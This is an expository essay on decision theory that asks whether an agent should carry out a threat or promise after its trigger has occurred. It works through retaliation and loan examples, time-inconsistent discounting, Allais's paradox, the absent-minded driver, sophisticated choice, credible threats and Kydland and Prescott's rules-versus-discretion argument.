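# Whether to carry out a conditional commitment once its trigger has occurred

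## The question and the terms it needs

A conditional commitment is a promise or threat to respond in a certain way if a certain event occurs. For example, a state warns that it will retaliate if a neighbour attacks, or a borrower promises to repay if a bank lends. Such commitments are useful because they influence what others do. The neighbour doesn't attack because it expects retaliation, and the bank lends because it expects repayment. But once the event has occurred, responding may leave the agent who made the commitment worse off and may no longer achieve anything. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent chooses, disagree about whether the agent should still respond.

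### The retaliation example

A defender faces a rival that may attack. The rival attacks with probability 0.5 if the defender makes no threat, and with probability 0.1 if the defender sincerely threatens to retaliate. The defender's payoff is 0 if there is no attack, −100 if it is attacked and doesn't retaliate, and −110 if it is attacked and retaliates, since retaliation repairs nothing and lowers the payoff by a further 10. These payoffs cover everything the defender cares about, including its reputation, any satisfaction in revenge and any harm to bystanders.

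| What the defender does | Chance of attack | Value if the attack comes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat and does not retaliate | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| Threatens sincerely and retaliates if the rival attacks | 0.1 | −110 | −11 |

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The expected utility of making the threat is therefore 0.1 × (−110) + 0.9 × 0 = −11, and that of not making it is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50. On the orthodox theory, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, so the defender should make the threat.

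Making an attack less likely reduces the defender's expected loss by 40, and the one-in-ten chance of losing another 10 by retaliating adds back only 1. Even a much weaker threat would leave the defender better off than the −50 expected without one, as long as it brought the chance of attack below 50/110, or about 0.45.

Now suppose the rival attacks anyway. The defender knows it will end with −100 if it holds fire and −110 if it retaliates. Neither choice can prevent the attack, which has already happened. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes this same moment, when the threat has lost its purpose and "only the commitment exists to motivate fulfillment". Should a rational defender, still free to do either, retaliate?

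A defender cannot count on the lower chance of attack while planning to hold fire if the attack comes. The figure of 0.1 applies to a sincere threat, and a defender who already plans to hold fire does not mean the threat. If the plan did work, it would be worth 0.1 × (−100) = −10, one better than keeping one's word. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, builds the same condition into a case about nuclear weapons, where a nation fears that its adversary would learn of a bluff through leaks or espionage. He concedes that bluffing is usually a promising course, so few real situations may satisfy the condition, though he notes that writers on nuclear strategy often claim that deterrence does. A defender could still mean the threat when making it and reconsider after the attack, but cannot plan to do so.

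Promises have the same structure. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner if he could trust him to stay silent. The prisoner is willing to promise silence, but once free he will no longer need the kidnapper's goodwill and will have good reason to talk. Both men can foresee this, so the promise may be useless. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could give the kidnapper material for blackmail, by confessing to a past act or committing a new one in front of him.

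### Trees, policies and plans

A decision tree shows a case like this in chronological order. By convention, squares mark the agent's choices, circles mark points where chance or someone else determines what happens, and each path ends in an outcome with a utility. In the retaliation example, the first square is the defender's choice whether to threaten. Both branches lead to a circle, where the rival either attacks or does not. If the rival attacks, the defender reaches a second square and chooses whether to retaliate. Unusually, the probabilities at the circle depend on what the defender intends to do at the second square.

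A policy is a rule that specifies what to do at every decision point that might be reached. One example is "Threaten, and retaliate if the rival attacks." Nine times in ten the defender never has to retaliate, but the prospect of retaliation deters the rival. A plan is a policy that the agent adopted earlier. A defender that had not considered the matter before the attack has no plan, though it can still work out afterwards which policy would have been best.

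The trigger of a conditional response is the event on which it depends, here the attack. Deterrence needs this condition, because a defender that would strike in any case gives its rival no reason to hold back. Schelling shows with a small two-player game that a party that wants to deter gains nothing by fixing its own choice in advance; it has to commit to a choice that depends on what the other party does.

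Judging a choice ex ante means judging it before knowing whether the trigger will occur, and judging it ex post means judging it after the trigger has occurred. Ex ante, the policy of threatening and retaliating is better than the policy of doing neither, with a value of −11 compared with −50. Ex post, holding fire is better than retaliating, with a value of −100 compared with −110. Dynamic inconsistency is this kind of mismatch, in which the best policy ex ante prescribes an act that is not best ex post. The mismatch can arise without the defender changing its mind, since it thought all along that an answered attack was worse than an unanswered one.

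### Four things called commitment

The word "commitment" covers at least four different things, and arguments about whether to honour a commitment easily slide from one to another.

Outside binding removes or penalises later options, so that following through no longer depends on the later choice. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so his refusal to pay more is genuine, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could, however, pay the third party to release the buyer, which is why Schelling thought such contracts weaker than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) distinguishes incentives like this, which make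 it worthwhile to follow one's earlier plan, from the more drastic measure of removing the power to do anything else. Its example of the second is Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The defender could use either method, by building a machine that retaliates automatically or by arranging to lose 15 if it ever failed to retaliate. The penalty would lower the value of holding fire to −115 and make retaliation, at −110, the better act.

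A public statement by itself does not change the defender's payoffs. It works by changing what the rival believes, and it may be a bluff. But some statements do change the payoffs. Schelling observed that government negotiators often seem to stir up public opinion at home until no concession would be forgiven. Their speeches then make backing down worse for them, and so become a form of outside binding.

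A private intention is the defender's resolve to retaliate if the rival attacks. It can exist without being announced, but it deters only if the rival has some way of discovering it. Kavka points out that an intention can have effects that do not depend on the intended act taking place, which he calls autonomous effects. People ordinarily form an intention because they want to do the thing or want what it will bring. In deterrence, the defender forms the intention for its autonomous effects and may have no wish to act on it. If the intention deters the attack, the occasion for acting on it never arises.

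A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. The agent need not have decided to have it, and others may be able to detect it. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. He also thought that truly vengeful people were the best able to convince others that they were vengeful. An intention is narrower than a disposition. Kavka argues that a tendency to retaliate counts as a rational intention only if it stems in the right way from the agent's own view of the reasons for retaliating. A tendency that comes from temper or upbringing would not qualify, however reliable it was.

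A defender might be called "committed" because it has announced a retaliation, even if its leaders have privately ruled it out. Another might be called "committed" because its hot-tempered leaders are certain to retaliate, even if they have not announced or decided anything. An argument about what the first should do after an attack may not apply to the second.

### Where the question is hard

Outside binding removes the conflict between the better policy ex ante and the better act ex post. If a machine launches the missiles, the defender has no choice left to make. If holding fire brings a penalty of 15, retaliation is the better act as well as part of the better policy. The conflict is also absent when the threatener would want to respond anyway. Schelling set such threats aside at the start, because someone who warns that he will fight if attacked, and who would do so even without the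 warning, is merely informing the other side of his incentives.

Reputation is a trickier case. When the same parties will meet again, carrying out a threat today makes the next one more credible, and Schelling held that threats often rest more on this long-run value than on any gain on the particular occasion. With enough future at stake, holding fire would be worth much less than −100, and retaliating might be the better choice. People who find it obvious that the defender should retaliate may well be thinking of such cases. The example excludes them by stipulating that its figures already include reputation. The defender can still hold fire without penalty, and the only reason to retaliate is that retaliation is part of the policy that was best beforehand.

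The modern idea of commitment goes back to two economists, Schelling and Strotz, who both published in 1956. Schelling came to it through bargaining. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he had not read, and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a problem with no adversary. He considered a single consumer who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, and asked whether the consumer would keep to the plan if free to reconsider it. In general he would not, even if everything turned out as he had expected, because in Strotz's model his tastes shift as the dates draw near.

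Schelling and Strotz both relied on arrangements that change what the later self can do or will want to do. Schelling looked for ways to rearrange incentives. Strotz recommended either precommitment, his name for outside binding, or choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. He gave one sentence to the possibility that an agent might simply stick to the plan with nothing to enforce it. In it he said that it is not rational to keep obeying a plan merely because it once looked optimal if it is not optimal now. Later writers have disputed that claim at length.

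Philosophers in this dispute distinguish three kinds of chooser. A naive chooser adopts the threat because −11 is better than −50, without asking whether it will follow through, and does not retaliate when the attack comes. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would not retaliate, so it rules out the sincere threat and accepts −50 unless it can find an external way to bind itself. A resolute chooser adopts the threat and, if the rival attacks, retaliates because that was the plan. Other philosophers prefer to assess the agent's disposition or whole policy rather than the single act.

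All of them can accept the arithmetic. The comparison of −11 with −50 bears on whether it was rational to make the commitment, and the comparison of −100 with −110 on whether it is rational to carry it out. They disagree about how an answer to the first question bears on the second. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) sorted the participants in the debate over nuclear deterrence, which concerned morality as much as rationality, by their positions on this issue. Kavka and David Lewis treat the threat and its execution as logically independent matters. David Gauthier and Dworkin himself hold that if the threat was legitimate (for Gauthier, if it was rational), carrying it out needs no separate justification. In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis rejects both Gauthier's inference from the rationality of the intention to the rationality of the action and the reverse inference. He insists that each question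 has to be answered on its own merits. Some of the objectors Gauthier considered did make the reverse inference, holding that forming the intention is rational only if retaliating would itself be the best act when the time came. By that standard, the defender cannot rationally form the intention that the threat requires, and it is left with −50 unless it can bind itself.

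## Why a policy that was best in advance can call for a worse act later

Most conditional plans are still worth carrying out once their trigger has occurred. A walker who decides at breakfast to put on a coat if it rains still wants the coat when the rain starts. Under ordinary conditions, one can prove that the policy that is best in advance prescribes acts that are also best later, whatever situation the agent ends up in. The proof needs several assumptions, and dynamic inconsistency can arise when one of them fails.

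### When the two judgments agree

Suppose that exactly one of several events will occur, and that the agent will learn which one before it has to act. The expected utility of a policy is then a sum with one term for each event:

EU(policy) = Σ P(E) × EU(policy given E)

Here Σ stands for the sum over all the events, P(E) is the probability of an event E, and EU(policy given E) is the expected utility of following the policy if E occurs.

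Suppose that after some event E, another course of action would yield d more than the one a policy prescribes. If switching to the better course after E changes nothing else in the sum, it raises the policy's total by P(E) × d. This increase is positive whenever E has a positive probability, so the original policy did not have the highest total. Therefore, when such switches leave the rest of the sum unchanged, the policy with the highest total must prescribe the best course after every event of positive probability. After an event of probability zero, it can prescribe anything without affecting its total.

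For example, suppose the defender in the retaliation case faces a rival that attacks with probability 0.3 regardless of threats. A policy of retaliating has an expected value of 0.3 × (−110) = −33, and a policy of holding fire has an expected value of 0.3 × (−100) = −30. Holding fire is therefore better by 3 in advance and by 10 once an attack has occurred.

The argument assumes that the agent has the same utilities before and after the event. The agent must also rank policies by expected utility, since otherwise the value of a policy need not be a sum of separate terms. And it must update its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that after learning E it gives each possibility the probability it previously gave that possibility given E. Under these assumptions, the agent maximises exactly the term EU(policy given E) after E. The argument also requires that changing what the policy prescribes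 after E does not change the probability of E, or the payoffs if some other event occurs. Finally, the agent must be able to tell where it is, or it could not change its act after E while leaving the rest of the policy alone.

Acts before the event may influence it. For example, a homeowner who fits an alarm makes a burglary less likely. The argument still holds, because it applies only to comparisons between policies that are identical up to the event.

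In a proof in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) split the sum in the same way. They also cite a well-known result that, for an agent with perfect recall, who never forgets what it has known or done, a policy is optimal if and only if following it never leads to a point where some other continuation has a higher expected utility. Their decision trees assign a fixed probability to each move of chance and a fixed payoff to each path, so they cannot represent a rival that reacts to the defender's intentions.

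### Tastes that change with time

The consumer in Strotz's model abandons his plan because his tastes change as the dates approach. Strotz attributed this change to discounting, which means giving future satisfactions less weight than present ones. He noted that the weight might depend on how close a date is or on the date itself. For example, a man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday. His birthday matters equally however far away it is, so it gives him no reason to revise a plan. If closeness matters, he may give the day more weight as it approaches.

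Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 11, and it halves the value of anything it cannot have immediately. On day 1 both rewards are in the future, so the agent compares 5 with 7.5 and plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 the smaller reward is available immediately and counts in full, while the larger one is still a day away. The agent now compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10, even though it has learned nothing new since day 1.

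This is a simple case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, describe as the most popular model of dynamically inconsistent choice in applied economic theory. Over three periods, the agent values a stream of consumption x₁, x₂, x₃ at

u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)]

The factor δ applies once for each period of delay. The factor β applies once to everything that is not immediate, which creates the bias towards the present. In the example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, and the agent has no reason to depart from its plan.

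Impatience alone does not cause a reversal. Suppose the agent has no special bias towards the present but multiplies a reward by 0.6 for each day of delay. On day 10 it prefers a reward of 10 that day to 15 the next day, which it values at 9. On day 1 it multiplies both values by the same factor, so it already prefers the smaller reward and plans to take it. Strotz proved that the consumer in his model will confirm his plan at every later date only if he discounts all future dates at a constant rate. In 1956, for example, he must weigh 1957 against 1958 exactly as he will in 1957.

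Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, reports that experimental evidence favours a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, rather than a constant discount rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more trivial indulgence. Such reversals are hard to detect outside the laboratory. As Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out, an abandoned plan does not show up in a person's choices, so economists usually look for indirect signs, such as a costly effort to restrict one's own future options. Strotz's examples, which Shefrin retells, include savings clubs that pay little interest and academics who have their salaries spread over twelve months instead of nine.

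An agent's actions can also change its tastes. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, discusses the economist Peter Hammond's case of a person considering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, and he would rather abstain than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. Hammond's point was that the reversal itself matters more than its cause.

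In all these cases the agent can calculate correctly at each date. But it uses different utilities later than it did when it made the plan, so the quantity it maximises on day 10 is not a term in the sum it maximised on day 1.

### Preferences that are not linear in probability

The next conflict can arise within minutes, even if the agent likes each outcome exactly as much as before. It comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised. In the first, a person can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise gets nothing. In experiments, most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

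No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility x. Preferring the certain million requires 1 > 0.10x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.10x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned Allais's choices into a problem about plans by splitting each one into two stages. In Lotito's account of Raiffa's version, an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one at nine o'clock. An orange ball brings a fixed prize. A white ball brings a choice between A, which is $1 million for certain, and B, which is a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white, and at 9.05, if the ball was white, it makes the choice. The prize for an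 orange ball determines which of Allais's two choices the announcement is equivalent to.

| Prize for an orange ball | Planning to take A gives | Planning to take B gives | Usual preference at 8.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | A |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | B |

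At 9.05, the agent has a white ball and can no longer win the prize for an orange one. If it considers only what it can still get, it faces the same choice in both versions. If it prefers A, it will abandon its plan in the version where an orange ball pays nothing. If it prefers B, it will abandon its plan in the version where an orange ball pays $1 million.

The decomposition fails here because the plan's value is not a sum of separate terms. Taking the risk in B seems worthwhile if the agent would probably have ended up with nothing, but foolish if it would probably have had a million. The agent's preferred choice after a white ball therefore depends on what it would have received after an orange one.

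Raiffa thought that the orange prize should make no difference to the choice, and that the agent should have no reason to announce one thing at 8.55 and do another at 9.05. Anyone who agrees with him on both points has to give up the usual pair of preferences, so his example is an argument for expected utility as well as an illustration of dynamic inconsistency. The economist Mark Machina replied that a risk the agent has already borne may still be relevant to its later choice.

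### Triggers that respond to the policy

In the retaliation example, the best policy calls for a worse act later because the defender's planned response to an attack affects the probability of the attack. Changing tastes and Allais's preferences cannot explain this conflict, since the defender has stable utilities and ranks policies by expected utility. Suppose the defender takes the policy of threatening and retaliating, and replaces retaliation with holding fire. The payoff after an attack improves from −110 to −100, but the defender can no longer make a sincere threat, so the chance of attack rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The proof assumed that one could change the response to an event without changing the event's probability.

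Once an attack has occurred, the defender assigns it probability 1, as conditionalisation requires, whether or not the defender retaliates. Retaliating therefore has no deterrent benefit to set against its extra loss of 10.

Promises work the same way, except that the agent wants the trigger to occur. Suppose a borrower gains 30 if it receives a loan and repays it, 50 if it keeps the money, and nothing if the bank refuses. These figures again include reputation and any penalty. The bank lends with probability 0.9 to a borrower that sincerely promises to repay, and 0.2 to one that does not.

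| What the borrower does | Chance of a loan | Value if the loan comes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise and keeps the money | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Promises sincerely and repays | 0.9 | 30 | 27 |

The promise is worth making if it raises the chance of a loan above one in three. But once the loan has arrived, the borrower is better off by 20 if it keeps the money.

Threats and promises have the same structure, but the average loss from carrying them out is very different. A successful threat makes its trigger rare, so the defender has to retaliate only one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The borrower has to repay nine times in ten, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, because a successful promise makes its trigger common. An agent that makes good promises will therefore often face a choice where keeping its word is worse ex post, while an agent that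 makes good threats may never face one.

Promises and threats also differ in what other people can observe. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, compares someone who has kept four promises with someone who has made four successful threats. The kept promises are evidence that the person will keep a fifth, but the successful threats give no new evidence that the person would carry out a fifth, because nobody tested them. To build a reputation for carrying out threats, a person must either sometimes fail to deter and then bear the burden of responding, or visibly invest in the threat. Reputation, which the retaliation example sets aside, is therefore a weaker reason for carrying out threats than for keeping promises, even where it applies.

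### Payoffs that depend on what one would have done

A policy can also affect what the agent receives in situations where the agent never has to act on it. Suppose that either event E or event F will occur, and the agent cannot change the probability of either. If E occurs, the agent can respond in a way that leaves it worse off. If F occurs, the agent has no decision to make, but another party rewards it if it would have responded that way in E. The other party might know how the agent would have responded by predicting its behaviour or inspecting its policy.

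Suppose the response costs c in E and brings a reward of b in F. Adopting the policy changes the agent's expected utility by

P(F) × b − P(E) × c

If this amount is positive, the policy that includes the response is better in advance. But if E occurs, the agent knows it will not receive b, and responding only reduces its payoff by c. The decomposition fails because what the agent would do after E affects the payoff in the term for F. Decision theorists study this structure in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, where a coin toss decides between the two events.

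With threats and promises, the policy is valuable because it changes how often the trigger occurs. Here, E occurs just as often whatever the policy is. When an agent pays in E, the whole benefit of its policy lies in a course of events that did not take place.

### Decision points that look alike

Piccione and Rubinstein found a case where the conflict arises with only one person involved. A driver sits in a bar, planning his way home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

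If he must choose the same act for every intersection, he should continue. That gets him to the motel, whereas exiting would always take him off at the first exit. But when he comes to an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to offer an even chance of getting home, and that chance is worth 2, compared with 1 for the motel. He knew all along that he would reach an intersection, so he has learned nothing. His preferences haven't changed either, yet he wants to change his plan.

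Choosing at random improves his prospects without removing the conflict. Let p be the probability with which he continues at each intersection. He reaches the motel with probability p² and gets home with probability p(1 − p). From the bar, his expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he follows this plan and arrives at an intersection. He always passes through the first one, and he reaches the second on two trips out of three. If he made the trip many times, three in five of the intersections at which he found himself would be first ones, so he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. At the second intersection, continuing with probability p is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff now appears to be

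0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. The original plan gives only 1.6, so he wants to halve his chance of continuing. But if he did so at every intersection, his trips would be worth 1 on average, less than the 4/3 expected from the original plan.

The only policy the driver would keep after this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider beliefs formed by dividing the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it. The driver then gives probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection and, by the same calculation, wants to continue with probability 5/12. He would keep to 2/3 only if he were certain he was at the first intersection, a belief they find unreasonable.

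The decomposition assumed that exactly one of the events would occur. But the driver can be at both the first and the second intersection on the same trip. Because he cannot tell the intersections apart, he cannot revise his act at one without revising it at the other.

Whether this is really inconsistent depends on what the driver controls when he reaches an intersection. The calculation that led to 1/3 assumes that he will do the same at any later intersection as he decides to do now. Suppose instead that he decides only about the present one and assumes he will continue with probability 2/3 if he has to choose again. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider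 in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein found some appeal in both ways of reasoning and thought that neither was valid in every case, but they said that the right rule for the driver is obviously to commit to the policy that is best in advance.

The example is less fanciful under an older interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein mention, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests but act in different places and cannot easily communicate. The organisation has to give its members simple instructions, and a member who follows these may not know what the others have already done. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two choices are correlated only because of his imperfect memory. Nobody reads his intentions or rewards him for a hypothetical act.

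### Why the source matters

An agent whose tastes change wants one thing when it makes the plan and another when it has to carry it out. On day 1 it would give up the 10 to get the 15, and on day 10 it would not. Whether it should keep to the plan depends on whether its earlier or later preferences should prevail. The answer may differ between a person who planned to save for old age but no longer wants to and a person who has outgrown a youthful ambition.

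The retaliation example involves no such disagreement, because the defender wants the same things before and after the attack. It therefore cannot excuse holding fire by saying that its preferences have changed. It also wanted to avoid the extra loss from the start, so it doesn't help to describe holding fire as giving in to temptation, as one might describe taking the 10. The same is true of an agent that faces the cost in E after hoping for the reward in F.

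The possible remedies also differ. An agent that discounted at a constant rate would keep to its plan for the two rewards, and an agent that maximised expected utility would have no trouble with the urn. The driver could count intersections on a notepad if the example allowed it. But the defender already has stable utilities, maximises expected utility and remembers everything. Raiffa could treat dynamic inconsistency as a sign that the usual preferences in Allais's choices were faulty. The defender's preferences have no such fault, so Raiffa's argument does not show that the defender should have preferred otherwise.

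Memory loss can make these cases hard to tell apart. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman on Monday. If a coin lands tails, they erase her memory of that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that the woman who wakes on Monday might not be willing to give up a chocolate so that the one who wakes on Tuesday could have three. If each cares only about herself, they want different things, much like the earlier and later selves in Strotz's model. But Piccione and Rubinstein's driver cares only about where the trip ends, so his preferences are the same at both intersections.

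Because of these differences, a conclusion about one case may not hold in another. Strotz said that it is not rational to obey a plan merely because it was once optimal, but he was writing about a consumer whose tastes had changed. Applying his conclusion to the defender requires a further argument that the benefits of deterrence stop counting once the attack has happened, even for an agent whose values have not changed.

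## Sophisticated choice, which adopts only plans that will be carried out

Strotz advised that a consumer who could not bind himself should choose the best plan among those he would actually follow. Hammond later applied the idea beyond consumption and, as Lotito recounts, named it sophisticated choice. An agent who chooses this way treats its own later choices as part of the situation it faces.

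### Working backwards from the last decision

Economists call the method backward induction. The agent starts at the last decisions in the tree and finds the option it will prefer at each one when it gets there. It crosses out the other options and replaces each decision with the result of the option that remains. The decisions one step earlier are now the last ones, so the agent repeats the procedure on them and continues until it reaches the present.

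In Hammond's example of the addictive drug, the last decision is whether to stop once one has started. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will then want to continue, so he rules out the plan of taking the drug for a while and stopping. That leaves addiction and abstinence, and he abstains. A naive chooser would start with the intention of stopping and become addicted.

In the retaliation example, the defender's last decision comes after an attack. Holding fire gives −100 and retaliating gives −110, so the defender will hold fire. It takes this as given when deciding whether to threaten. A sincere threat requires an intention to retaliate, and the defender cannot intend what it is sure it won't do. This rules out the policy worth −11 and leaves the defender with −50.

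The defender would therefore pay for a binding device. A machine that retaliated automatically would restore the policy worth −11, so the defender gains by buying it at any price below 39. A penalty above 10 for failing to retaliate might achieve the same result for less, since a defender that retaliates never pays it. Similarly, the borrower in the loan example expects 10 if it can't promise sincerely and 27 if it can, so it would pay up to 17 for an enforceable contract.

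Foresight puts the sophisticated defender at a disadvantage here. A naive defender sincerely believes its own threat to retaliate, but changes its mind after an attack. If the rival can detect sincerity but can't foresee the change of mind, the naive defender expects −10, the same as from a successful bluff. The sophisticated defender has the same payoffs but expects −50, because it foresees that it wouldn't retaliate and so can't sincerely threaten to. The naive defender loses this advantage if the rival can predict its actions.

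Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, formalize the procedure for an agent deciding when to stop, such as a gambler in a casino. At each date the sophisticated agent picks the act it now values most, given what it will actually choose at each later date. The naive agent ignores those later choices. It may plan to keep playing while it wins and leave once it loses, but then do the reverse, because it distorts probabilities and the distortion changes how it ranks its options as play goes on.

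Hu and Zhou also show how experience could turn a naive agent into a sophisticated one. After each round, the agent observes what it actually did, assumes it will behave the same way in future, and chooses its best present act on that assumption. The assumption may be wrong at first, because training also changes the later choices. But each round makes the choice on at least one more date match the sophisticated plan, starting from the last date and working backwards, so an agent with T periods to plan for needs at most T − 1 rounds. The proof concerns an idealised learner and does not establish that real gamblers learn this way.

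A sophisticated agent's choices are consistent over time in the sense that it always does what it planned to do. It achieves this by adopting a less ambitious plan. In the retaliation example, the policy that is best in advance still requires the defender to retaliate after an attack, when retaliating is the worse option. The defender avoids acting against its plan only because it never adopts that policy.

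### Credible threats

Game theorists apply the same reasoning to situations with several players. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. If the firm enters, the monopolist can either share the market or fight, for instance by cutting prices. If we set their two free parameters to 2 and ½, the payoffs are as follows.

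| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Monopolist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant enters and the monopolist shares | ½ | 0 |
| The entrant enters and the monopolist fights | −½ | −1 |

The monopolist would like to threaten to fight if the entrant enters. If the entrant believes the threat, it stays out, and the monopolist never has to fight. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In a second Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the monopolist shares. Kreps and Wilson find the first less plausible because it depends on the entrant expecting the monopolist to fight once entry has taken place, when fighting would only lower the monopolist's payoff by 1.

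The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard that excludes such equilibria. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at some decision point and includes everything that can follow. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones they never reach. In the entry game, the monopolist must therefore choose its better option after an entry, even if no one expects an entry, so only the equilibrium with entry and sharing is subgame perfect.

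A threat is credible if the threatener would find it best to carry it out once the trigger occurred. By this definition, neither the monopolist's threat to fight nor the defender's threat to retaliate is credible. Outside binding makes a threat credible by changing what is best after the trigger. The definition also applies to promises, and the borrower's promise to repay is not credible.

### Rules and discretion in economic policy

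A government faces the same problem when citizens anticipate the government's future choices. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that chooses the best measure in each period, given what has already happened and that it will choose later measures in the same way. They called such a policy consistent and argued that it generally produces worse results than following a fixed rule.

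One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people knew that the government would never build the dams, they would not live on the plain. But they know that it will protect them if enough of them move in, so they build, and the government then has to pay for flood control. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building there would prevent this.

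Most people already accept the need for a rule about patents. After someone has invented a product, letting everyone copy it is more efficient than protecting a monopoly. Yet few would recommend that governments abolish each patent as soon as the invention exists, because inventors would expect this and have less reason to invent. Economists instead compare patent rules by their overall effects, including those on inventors' incentives.

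Kydland and Prescott's main application was to inflation. They assumed that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, x actual inflation and xᵉ expected inflation, while the positive number λ measures how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose that λ is 1, the natural rate is 5, and society's loss in each period is u + x²/4. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by choosing inflation of 2, which cuts unemployment to 3 and the loss from 5 to 4. But people can work this out, so they come to expect inflation of 2. The government's best choice is still 2, because returning to zero would push unemployment up to 7. Unemployment therefore remains at 5 and the loss is 6, whereas under a rule of zero inflation the loss would have been 5.

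The loss arises even when policymakers consider the whole future and share an agreed, unchanging social objective, as Kydland and Prescott assumed. A later policymaker has no reason to consider how the expectation of its decision affected what people did earlier, since they have already done it. The defender is in the same position after an attack. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize described this time-consistency problem as their key insight and noted that it affects many kinds of policy, from tax rates to monetary policy.

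Their argument supports binding officials from outside, such as with a law that later officials cannot easily change. It doesn't show that an official without such a law should act as if one existed. In the inflation example, an official who chose zero inflation when everyone expected 2 would raise that period's loss from 6 to 7.

### The premises of the argument

Three premises together imply that a rational defender without a binding device should not adopt the plan of threatening and retaliating:

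1. Separability: what is rational at a point of decision depends only on what can still happen from there on.
2. Prediction: the agent correctly predicts, when it chooses a plan, what it will choose at each later point.
3. Feasibility: a plan is a real option only if the agent will carry it out.

After an attack, the only outcomes still possible are worth −100 and −110, so separability makes holding fire the rational choice. A rational defender predicts that it will hold fire, so feasibility requires it to exclude the plan of retaliating from the comparison. The best remaining plan is worth −50.

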